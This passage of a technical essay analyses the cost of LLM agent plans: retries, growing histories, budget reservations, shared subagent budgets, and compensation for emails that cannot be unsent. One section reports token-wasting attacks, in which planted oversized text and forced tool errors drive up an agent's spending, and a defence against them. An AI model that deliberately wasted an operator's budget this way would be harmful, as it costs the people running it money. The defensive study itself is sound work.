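Suppose a million input tokens cost $2.50 and a million output tokens cost $10. A call with 6,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 cents. If the model also generates 20,000 reasoning tokens, charged at the output rate, the call costs 22.5 cents, although the plan's text and the visible answer are the same.

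An operator can limit most of these parts before the call, but each limit has a weakness:

| Part | How to limit it in advance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Count the tokens and shorten the text if necessary | The provider may add text of its own |
| Visible output | Set the provider's maximum output length | The answer may break off halfway |
| Reasoning | Use the provider's setting for reasoning, if there is one | The ordinary output limit may not cover it |
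| Tool fees | Limit the number of calls | A result from a free tool becomes input that the model charges for |
| Waiting time | Set a timeout | The provider may still charge for the abandoned call |

### The price of trying again

Suppose each attempt at a step fails with probability ε, and that a check, which costs c times as much as the attempt, always detects the failure. If the plan repeats each step until it passes, the average number of attempts per step is 1/(1 − ε). Zhao and colleagues therefore give the average cost of n steps, measured in model calls, as

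n × (1 + c) / (1 − ε).

When GPT-6 Astra was measured on arithmetic with sixteen-digit numbers, it got 4.9% of steps wrong, and a check cost 0.874 times as much as an attempt. Sixteen steps should then cost 16 × 1.874 / 0.951, or about as much as 31.5 unchecked attempts. Nearly all of the extra cost comes from the checks, which would bring the total to about 30 even if the model never made a mistake.

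The formula gives an average, and with unlimited retries there is no maximum. If a plan makes at most M attempts at each step, the average number of attempts is (1 − εᴹ)/(1 − ε), and the most it can make is M. Take the plan that summarises the newest 200 messages at up to four cents each, which costs at most $8 without retries. Suppose that it may now try each message three times, and that it can recognise a failure for free. If every call costs the full four cents, the results are:

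| Chance that an attempt fails | Average cost | Most it can cost | Messages left without a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | $8.41 | $24 | about 1 in 8,500 |
| 50% | $14 | $24 | 1 in 8 |

A retry setting that adds 41 cents to the average bill triples the cost bound. Retries in different parts of a system also multiply. If the plan, the tool it uses and the software that contacts the model each make up to three attempts, one line of the plan can lead to 27 calls to the model.

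These averages assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Zhao and colleagues found that the model's error rate varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, so a single rate didn't describe their data. In an agent plan, a step that fails because an address is wrong will fail every time until the plan runs out of attempts.

Checking after every step isn't always the cheapest method. A plan can instead check after every k steps and go back to the last good result if the check fails. When k divides n, the average cost is

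(n/k) × (k + c) / (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For 16 steps and a 4.9% error rate, counting each check as one call, this gives about 34 calls with a check after every step, 24 with one after every four, and 38 with a single check at the end. Zhao and colleagues measured 24.2 calls with a check after every four steps. Their checker was an ordinary program, but they also counted each check as one call. The method suits calculations better than most agent plans, because going back to an earlier step doesn't undo actions such as sending an email.

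### Histories that grow

A model retains nothing between calls, so an agent usually sends the whole history again each time. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the first call has 1,000 input tokens, the second 2,000 and the twentieth 20,000. The total for n steps is 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2. Twenty steps use 210,000 input tokens and forty use 820,000, so doubling the steps almost quadruples the cost. Multiplying the price of the first call by forty would give a figure about twenty times too low.

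A plan can avoid this by sending each step only the earlier results it needs. In a test with chains of 16 problems, Zhao and colleagues found that sending the full history used 35,124 input tokens per chain, while sending only what each problem required used 3,217. Sending the full history also got slightly fewer chains right, 67 of 70. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed. In an earlier round of the same experiment, allowing for this discount reduced the difference from about 11 times to about 3 times.

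### Sixty-three overruns

Retries and growing histories have both cost people money. The independent researcher Sajjad Khan compiled *Token Budgets*, the June 2026 catalogue of budget overruns, by searching the public problem reports of 21 open-source projects on GitHub for terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "token limit". Khan kept 110 of 167 candidates. Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns that a user reported. Most of the rest are requests for a budget feature or statements by developers that their software lacks one. A second person classified the reports independently and mostly agreed about which were confirmed.

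Khan also sorted all 110 entries by cause:

| Main cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that users couldn't see properly | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 |
| No budget feature | 12 |
| Delegation to other agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

These counts are rough. The two raters agreed only moderately on the causes, partly because one overrun can have several. For example, an agent that retries a failed call and adds each error message to its history has both a retry loop and a growing context.

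One user reported losing about $2,150, the largest documented loss. Another user spent $235 in four days when a coding agent got stuck condensing its own history. In a third case, a component meant to observe an agent sent up to two million tokens in a single call. There are stories of much larger losses. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) repeats one from another source, about a team whose agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

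The catalogue shows that overruns recur in many separate projects, but not how often they happen. Khan chose projects partly because they had a budget setting or a complaint about costs, then searched them for more complaints. Nobody counted the runs that stayed within budget. As a partial check, Khan looked at 20 popular agent projects not selected for budget problems and found similar reports in 12. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from the choice of projects, but it doesn't give the risk for any one run.

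Khan found no case where a developer fixed the fault before any user had paid for it, as one would expect from a collection of complaints. Many of the fixes took only a day or two, which suggests that the faults were easy to correct once somebody had seen the bill.

### Reserving money before each call

Khan's remedy is to set aside enough money for a call before making it:

1. Estimate the input tokens, add the most output the model may write, and convert the total into money.
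2. If this is more than the remaining budget, refuse the call.
3. Otherwise, subtract it from the budget and make the call.
4. When the provider reports the actual cost, return the difference to the budget.

BOSS makes the same check in tokens. Total use stays within the budget as long as no call uses more tokens than were reserved for it. This holds even if the plan is faulty, because the check will eventually refuse a call in a retry loop.

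The difficult part is estimating the input. The number of tokens in a text depends on how the provider divides it up, and the standard estimator in *Token Budgets* works from the text's length in bytes with a safety margin. Here is how the three estimators that Khan tested compare:

| Estimator | Reservation compared with actual cost | Delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | usually quoted as 4 to 6 times | negligible |
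| Adaptive, which adjusts to earlier calls | about 2 times | negligible |
| Direct token count | about 1 time | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

A large reservation can stop a plan too early, even though it isn't a charge. In one of Khan's tests, an agent with a budget of five cents had 40 small tasks. It completed 22, spent 4.04 cents and refused the other 18. The average call had cost about 0.18 cents, so the 0.96 cents left could have paid for roughly five more. But reservations averaged 5.64 times the actual cost, or a little over one cent, so the next reservation would have exceeded the budget.

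Khan compared this approach with five common ways to limit an agent, using a task that kept failing and a budget of two cents. Three of them counted steps or turns, and two tracked money but checked it only after each call. All five exceeded the budget in all 30 runs, while the reservations never did. These runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the model's settings made it behave almost identically every time. A better test varied the randomness of two models over 160 runs, and no run exceeded its budget.

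None of this needs special software. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter that used the same estimates worked just as well.

### Three subagents and one budget

Several agents that share a budget can overspend it even if each one checks it first. Khan gave three subagents a shared budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each had one call to make, with an estimated cost of 31 units and an actual cost of 23. In the simplest design, each subagent checked the budget, made its call and then recorded the cost. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so each found 60 units available and went ahead, and together they spent 69 units.

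This happened in all 30 runs. Khan also tested three designs that prevent it. Two use a lock, which lets only one subagent at a time check the budget and reserve money from it. The third divides the budget into separate parts before the subagents start.

| Design | Budget | Calls made | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget without a lock | 60 | 3 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared budget with a lock, in Python | 60 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
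| Shared budget with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Divided budget, in Rust | 60 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Divided budget, in Rust | 100 | 3 | 0 of 30 |

The safe designs also waste some of the budget. Sixty units would cover two calls at their actual cost of 23 each, but two reservations of 31 come to 62, so the lock allows only one call at a time. Dividing the budget gives each subagent 20 units, which isn't enough for any call.

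A lock works only if the programmer remembers to use it. In Khan's Rust library, a program can use each budget value only once, as with the tokens in LFPL. If a programmer gives the same budget to two subagents, the compiler rejects the program. The type system prevents some mistakes that would bypass the limit, but the subtraction at run time is still what limits the cost.

### When a call costs more than its reservation

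Hidden reasoning breaks the guarantee because a reservation based on the usual output limit could be far too small. According to *Token Budgets*, that limit doesn't cover a model's reasoning, which can be 5 to 50 times as long as its visible answer. A limit that covers reasoning would remove the problem, so an operator needs to know exactly which tokens a provider's limit counts.

Khan recommends limiting reasoning with the provider's own setting and adding that maximum to each reservation. For instance, 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million add about 1.5 cents. This is safe if the provider enforces the limit, but it raises reservations further above the actual cost. On models with extended reasoning, Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

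The method also relies on providers to report costs correctly, because it returns the unused part of each reservation to the budget. The catalogue's sources include several reports of missing or wrong usage figures. Khan simulated 1,000 runs in which the provider reported only half of the true cost, and 666 went over budget, by an average of 13.9% across all the runs. When the provider reported only a fifth, every run went over, by an average of 138%. Comparing the records with the true bill after every three calls reduced the average excess to 23%. Never returning unused money to the budget avoids this problem, but then every call uses up its full reservation.

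### Budgets that agents pass on

*Agent Contracts* extends budgets to agents that hire other agents. A contract states what an agent receives, what it must produce, which tools it may use, how much it may spend, how long it has, what counts as success, and what ends the work. If the agent delegates part of the work, it writes a smaller contract for each subagent. The subagents' combined budgets may not exceed the delegating agent's own.

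Suppose an agent has $10, keeps $1 for itself and gives three subagents $3 each. Each subagent can divide its $3 among further subagents but can't add to it. However many agents there are and however deeply they nest, their budgets never total more than $10. This limits cost much better than a depth limit does. The earlier plan, which used a subagent for every message from 5,000 customers, could cost $1,050 even with a depth limit of 3. With a budget of $10 to divide, it would have to stop at $10, with most of the messages unread.

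When money is divided among subagents instead of shared, one can run out while another has plenty left. Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10% to 15% in reserve and returning unused money to a common pool as agents finish.

The rule limits what agents receive, but whether it also limits what they use depends on when the system checks. Ye and Tan check after each call, so their monitor can stop only the next one. They tested three agents working in sequence on 50 research topics, with at most 100,000 tokens per topic. The agents' budgets never added up to more than that, but in one run an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. If the others had used the remaining 60,000, the total would have been 116,000. Reserving the most a call could use before making it prevents this overrun, and when Khan tested Agent Contracts with a check before each call, it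 stayed within budget.

Their largest saving came from a different experiment, in which one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it:

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | none | 50,000 |
| Most rounds of revision | 6 | 3 |
| Average tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

This is a 90% reduction, but little of it can be due to the token limit, because the average run with a contract used less than a tenth of its limit. Agents with contracts also had fewer rounds and received regular updates on their remaining budget. The average without contracts was high partly because of a few enormous runs, which are the kind that budgets are most needed to prevent. The difference in problems solved was too small to rule out chance, though a reviewer might still care about solving seven fewer problems in every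 hundred.

### An account for each part of the plan

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks that waste an agent's money. An attacker might put a huge block of text in a document that the agent will read, or make a tool return errors so that the agent keeps retrying. The agent may still finish its task, so nobody notices a problem until the bill arrives.

Their system, BA-Agent, starts from a fixed graph of subtasks, which shows what each one has to achieve and which others must finish first. The agent can change how it carries out a subtask but can't add new ones. A trusted program outside the agent controls the budget in four ways:

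- Each subtask receives tokens once, when it becomes ready to start. The amount depends on what similar tasks have needed in normal runs and on the size of the subtask's first call. Restarting or renaming the subtask doesn't provide more.
- Every model call first reserves its input tokens plus the most output it may produce.
- When a subtask ends, a short summary in a fixed format replaces its history, so the context doesn't keep growing.
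- If a subtask fails or runs out of tokens, it can draw on a recovery fund. All the subtasks share this fund, nobody can refill it, and the number of recovery attempts is limited.

All the accounts and the fund come out of one total, so the plan can't exceed that total if the metering is correct. A reviewer can see the list of subtasks and the overall limit before the run. The size of each account is an estimate from earlier runs, so it doesn't guarantee that the subtask will finish.

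Chen and colleagues tested the system on customer-service and similar tasks. For comparison, they used an agent that had the same graph but none of the budget controls. These are the results for the model Qwen3.8-Flash:

| Condition | Tokens without controls | Tokens with controls | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal tasks | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% | 76% |
| Largest tool results | 912,800 | about 211,000 | – | 3 points lower |
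| Most planted text | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| Most tool errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

The controls added almost no overhead on normal tasks and saved 77% of the tokens when tools returned enormous results. Against planted text, they saved 23% of the tokens, but the system completed noticeably fewer tasks, so an attacker who can't drive up token use may still be able to stop the work.

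Without the recovery fund, the success rates under the three kinds of attack were 21%, 23% and 31%. With it, they were 64% under large tool results, 58% under planted text and 55% under tool errors. An operator who strictly limits each subtask and sets nothing aside for recovery should expect many subtasks to stop unfinished.

The guarantee depends on the provider keeping each call within its reservation. If a call costs more, BA-Agent ends the run, but only after the money is spent. Hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover would cause such an overrun.

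### Can a model predict its own cost?

Accounts based on earlier runs don't help with a new kind of task, but the agent could estimate what it will need from the plan and its progress so far. Lin, Wang and colleagues tested this in *BAGEN* (June 2026) with five models on four kinds of task. They let each agent work without a budget and recorded what it used. Then they showed the same model its work up to each point and asked it either to give a range for how much more it would use or to declare the task impossible.

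This table shows how often the range contained the true figure, in runs that ended in success:

| Task | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in software | 6.5% | 44.3% |
| Answering questions by searching | 0% | 36.5% |
| Solving puzzles with sliding boxes | 8.8% | 46.4% |
| Managing a warehouse | 17.3% | 50.2% |

The best result was correct about half the time. On every task, every model underestimated its remaining cost more often than it overestimated it, which is the dangerous direction. A reviewer can't treat such a range as a cost bound, and doubling the upper figure would be a guess.

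The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better. But the models that completed the most tasks weren't reliably the best at estimating, so greater ability may not be enough. When Lin and colleagues trained a small model on the puzzle task, the share of its ranges that contained the true cost rose from 10.5% to 47%, but what it learned about one task carried over poorly to others.

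The models were also slow to detect failure. In runs that would eventually fail, they still predicted that the task was possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping each run as soon as the model predicted that the task was impossible would still have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in the failed runs, depending on the model, but would have reduced the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That is a good trade-off for a puzzle, but if a plan has cancelled a flight and not yet issued the refund, stopping because of a mistaken prediction could cost the customer more than the saved tokens are worth.

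## What would a reviewer learn about one plan from each method?

Suppose a company wants to send its customers summaries of their support tickets, and an agent writes this plan:

```
for each customer                     (at most 200)
  for each of the customer's tickets  (at most 50)
    ask a model to classify the ticket, trying up to 3 times
  ask a model to summarise the customer's tickets
  email the summary to the customer
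```

Assume that every model call costs one cent, even if it fails, and that emails are free. If nothing fails, each customer needs 51 calls, so the plan makes 10,200 calls and costs $102. If every ticket takes three attempts, then n customers with m tickets each need

n(3m + 1) = 200 × 151 = 30,200 calls,

which cost $302.

### What each method reports

The table shows what a reviewer would know before the run. The last column covers a case where the ticket system ignores the limit of 50 and one customer has 5,000 tickets.

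| Method | Most the plan can spend | Will it finish its work? | If one customer has 5,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of termination | no figure | yes | still no figure |
| Polynomial-time certificate | no figure | yes | still no figure |
| Static cost analysis | $302 | yes | the plan could cost $450.50 |
| Limit of ten million operations | about $5,000 | yes | the plan finishes and the limit never applies |
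| Fuel that limits nesting to 300 levels | over $1,000 | yes | the plan stops with an error |
| Fuel that limits model calls to 15,000 | $150 | not known | the plan stops at $150 |
| Cap of $150 | $150 | not known | the plan stops at $150 |

The proof of termination and the polynomial-time certificate would look the same for a far more expensive plan. If someone typed 1,000 attempts instead of 3, the plan could make ten million calls and cost $100,000. It would still stop, and the number of calls would still be a polynomial in the lengths of the lists.

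Static analysis bounds this plan's cost in dollars, and its formula shows which prices matter most. Raising the price of a summary from one cent to five would add $8 to the bound, while raising the price of a classification from one cent to two would add $300, so the classification price is the one to check first. The analysis also bounds the number of emails at 200, which a reviewer may care about even though emails are free.

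If each model call and the code around it use 20 operations, the worst case needs about 600,000 operations, or 6% of the operation limit. The interpreter would stop the plan only after 500,000 calls, which would cost $5,000.

What a reviewer learns from fuel depends on what a unit stands for. If fuel limits nesting, 300 units are enough for this plan, because the depths of its three loops add up to a little over 250. With longer customer lists and different ticket counts, the same 300 units could allow more than 100,000 calls. If all calls share the fuel and each model call uses one unit, 15,000 units work like a $150 cap, as long as every call costs a cent.

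### When the assumptions fail

A customer with 5,000 tickets can need 15,001 calls, which cost $150.01. If the other 199 customers have 50 tickets each, the total can reach $450.50, about 50% more than the bound. A $150 cap limits the bill, but if the customer with 5,000 tickets comes first in the list, 15,000 classification attempts can use up the whole budget. The plan then stops just before the first summary, and nobody gets an email.

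Hidden retries would make the bound even less accurate. If the software that contacts the model also tries each call up to three times, the plan can make 90,600 calls and cost $906.

A cap works for any number of tickets or retries, but only if the models' prices are known. Docker's *Budget*, from the manual for a tool that runs agents, warns that a model without a known price adds nothing to the recorded cost. A $150 cap on such a model would never take effect. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a stricter rule, under which the platform won't start a session with a budget if any model in the session has no list price. Both systems check spending only between steps, so spending can slightly exceed the cap. In Anthropic's example, a session with a 50-cent budget stops at 53 cents.

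A cap may also cover less than the reviewer thinks. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that reserving money before each paid action keeps a task within its budget. But the proof covers one task at a time, so two runs of this plan with $150 each can spend $300. To address this, the paper adds a second budget for the person or organisation behind the tasks, which carries over from one task to the next. In a software kit from Anthropic, the dollar limit counts only what the current call to the agent spends, so it leaves out earlier spending when someone resumes an old session.

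### Ninety-nine emails

In the worst case, each customer costs $1.51, so the first 99 cost $149.49. The remaining 51 cents pay for three attempts at each of the hundredth customer's first 17 tickets. Then the plan stops, with 99 emails sent and 101 customers still waiting.

Ethereum would reverse such a run, but an email system can't take back 99 emails. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, points out that messages and payments often can't be undone because they are in systems the agent doesn't own. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back what an agent has done.

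Running the plan again unchanged would make things worse. It would start with the first customer and send the same 99 people a second email, and it could stop at the same ticket. The company would then have spent $300, and the hundredth customer would still be waiting.

### Checking the budget before the first email

Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for designers of online services, advises them to identify the steps that nobody can undo and to put them after all the critical checks. For this plan, the most useful check is to count the tickets. Reading the ticket lists changes nothing and needs no model, so the plan can do it before spending any money. If there are t tickets in total, 200 customers need at most

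3t + 200 calls.

A budget of $150 is therefore enough for up to 4,933 tickets. If the customers average 20 tickets each, the plan can cost at most $122, so it can safely start. If one customer has 5,000 tickets, the plan stops before the first model call, so the reviewer finds out about the problem for free. The plan must save the lists it counted and work from them, because new tickets may arrive during the run.

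This check would reject a run with 10,000 tickets, even though the run would cost only $102 if no call failed. A less strict version checks that at least $1.51 is left before processing each customer's tickets. In the worst case, the plan then stops after 99 customers with 51 cents unspent and no customer's tickets left partly processed.

The plan could also hold back its emails until the rest of the work is done. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents' tools. The system immediately carries out actions that can be undone, such as hotel reservations. It holds emails and payments until every step that belongs with them has succeeded, and discards them if a step fails.

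They tested it with 500 emails that should not go out because something had gone wrong, such as a failed tool or a timeout. The results for some of the methods they compared were:

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Send at once and compensate afterwards | 400 |
| Go back to a checkpoint and repeat | 200 |
| Hold emails back | 0 |
| Hold emails back, but with email wrongly labelled | 300 |

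Every method still delivered 500 emails that should go out. Two older techniques also sent no unwanted emails, but they required programmers to write more code for each tool. The test didn't include an exhausted budget among its faults, though holding emails back should work the same way in that case. The last row shows how much depends on somebody labelling each tool correctly.

If the customer plan held back all 200 emails and the budget ran out, no customers would get an email, instead of 99. Holding back the emails would be right for an announcement that everyone should receive together, but a ticket summary is useful on its own, so 99 good summaries are better than none. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend grouping only actions that have to succeed or fail together, which here means the work for one customer.

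Holding emails back also can't guarantee that all of them go out. The system releases them one at a time, so if the mail server fails after the first 120, the other 80 customers get nothing. The paper explains that no software on the agent's side can prevent this, because ordinary email servers can't accept a group of messages as a single unit.

### Making up for what has already happened

If an action has already taken effect, a further action can sometimes make up for it. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, worked this out for database jobs that take hours or days. They split a job into steps T₁ to Tₙ and pair each step with a compensating step, C₁ for T₁ and so on. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either all the steps finish, or the run goes

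T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁,

which means that it stops after step j and compensates for the finished steps in reverse order. They called such a job a saga.

A compensating step makes up for an earlier step without necessarily restoring the old state. If a step books a seat on a flight, its compensating step subtracts one from the number of bookings rather than putting back the old number, because other people may have booked seats in the meantime. If a step sends a letter, Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest sending a second letter that explains the problem. They admit that there may be no way to compensate for a step that fires a missile.

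For the 99 customers, compensation would mean sending 99 more emails, which would probably confuse people who had received a good summary. Compensation would make more sense if the first emails contained a mistake. But if a model writes each correction, the corrections cost 99 cents in total, and no budget is left for them. A plan that relies on compensation therefore has to set money aside for it before sending anything.

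Compensation can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that it is a separate action, which needs its own permissions and may not reverse every consequence. Some systems leave the details to a model. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises one of them, SagaLLM, for asking a model to work out the inputs for compensating actions, since the model might invent them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) instead requires explicit compensation instructions for every action with outside effects. This is better for a reviewer, who can check those instructions along with the rest of the plan.

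### Continuing with the hundredth customer

Garcia-Molina and Salem also describe a way to avoid compensation altogether. If every step will succeed when the system repeats it often enough, an interrupted job can resume from its last checkpoint. Their example is a bank that calculates interest for each of its accounts. The system only has to remember the number of the current step.

The customer plan has the same structure. It can record each customer as finished after sending the email, and a later run can start with the hundredth customer. The remaining 101 customers cost at most $152.51, so a second budget of $150 could still be slightly too small.

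This is safe only if repeating a step does no harm. Classifying a ticket again wastes a few cents, but sending an email again bothers a customer. If the computer crashes after the plan emails customer 40 but before it records the email, the next run will email customer 40 again. If the plan records the email before sending it, a crash between those steps means customer 40 never gets it. Stopping at a budget limit is less dangerous than a crash if the system stops only before model calls, because the plan makes no model call between sending an email and recording it.

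The usual solution is to give each email an identifier, such as the job number and the customer, so that the email service can ignore a repeat. This works only if the service checks for repeats. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* explains that an agent's own records can't make up for a service that doesn't. An error message doesn't prove that the email wasn't sent, because the service may have sent it before the error occurred. In the Atomix test, the checkpoint method sent unwanted emails because it repeated calls that had already taken effect.

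Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the point of no return in such a job the pivot. The system can undo its work before the pivot but has to finish after it, so every later step must be safe to repeat. For each customer in this plan, the pivot is sending the email, and the only later step is recording that the customer is finished.

### Asking the reviewer for more

A system can also pause when it reaches its budget and let the user decide whether to continue. On Anthropic's platform, a paused session keeps its history and working files, and it continues automatically when someone raises or removes the limit. GitHub's *Configure a session limit* describes a similar pause for its coding agent, where the user has to decide before the session can go on. Docker's tool instead ends the run without offering to continue, on the grounds that someone set the limit deliberately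 and should have to edit the settings to change it.

A pause seems better for this plan, because the reviewer should find out what happened before paying another $152. The plan can run out of money as early as the hundredth customer only if almost every ticket so far has taken three attempts. That suggests a fault, perhaps a change in the format of the tickets, and some of the 99 emails may summarise tickets that the model failed to classify.

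### How likely is the plan to finish?

A reviewer choosing a budget would also like to know the chance that it will be enough. The plan may have a deadline too. If each call takes two seconds and the plan makes them one at a time, 30,200 calls take almost 17 hours.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On Time, Within Budget*, study workflows with a fixed set of subtasks, a budget and a deadline. Their system starts with estimates, from earlier runs, of how often each available model succeeds at each subtask and how much it writes. It can make several attempts at once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

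1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has an even chance of success, at least one of four attempts will succeed about 94% of the time. Before each round, the system simulates many ways of finishing the remaining work and chooses the models and numbers of attempts that most often finish within both limits. After the round, it uses the actual results to plan again.

In simulations based on recorded attempts at mathematical proofs, the system finished this share of the workflows:

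| Budget | 15 minutes | 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 64.5% | 64.6% |
| $1 | 82.8% | 86.6% |
| $20 | 84.7% | 96.4% |

With a budget of five cents, the extra time made almost no difference, because the money ran out first. Raising the budget from $1 to $20 helped much more when the deadline was longer.

The same simulations can estimate the chance of success before the run starts. According to Wang and colleagues' formula, 1,000 simulated runs are enough to estimate it to within about 4 percentage points with 95% confidence, if the estimated success rates are right.

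For the customer plan, a simulation would show how much depends on those rates. If attempts fail independently of one another, the earlier formula for limited retries gives the average cost, and with 10,000 tickets the total will be very close to it:

| Chance that an attempt fails | Average cost | Chance of finishing within $150 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | $107 | almost certain |
| 30% | $141 | almost certain |
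| 40% | $158 | almost none |

Zhao and colleagues measured the first rate for arithmetic. Near-certain failure changes to near-certain success at about 35%, so a reviewer who estimated 30% when the true rate was 40% would expect the wrong outcome. Wang and colleagues found their own system less sensitive. When they added large errors to its estimated success rates, the share of workflows it finished fell by at most 6 percentage points. But their system can switch models and change the number of attempts as it runs, and the customer plan can't. Their workflows, such as proofs, also have no outside effects when they fail, whereas the customer plan may already have sent emails.
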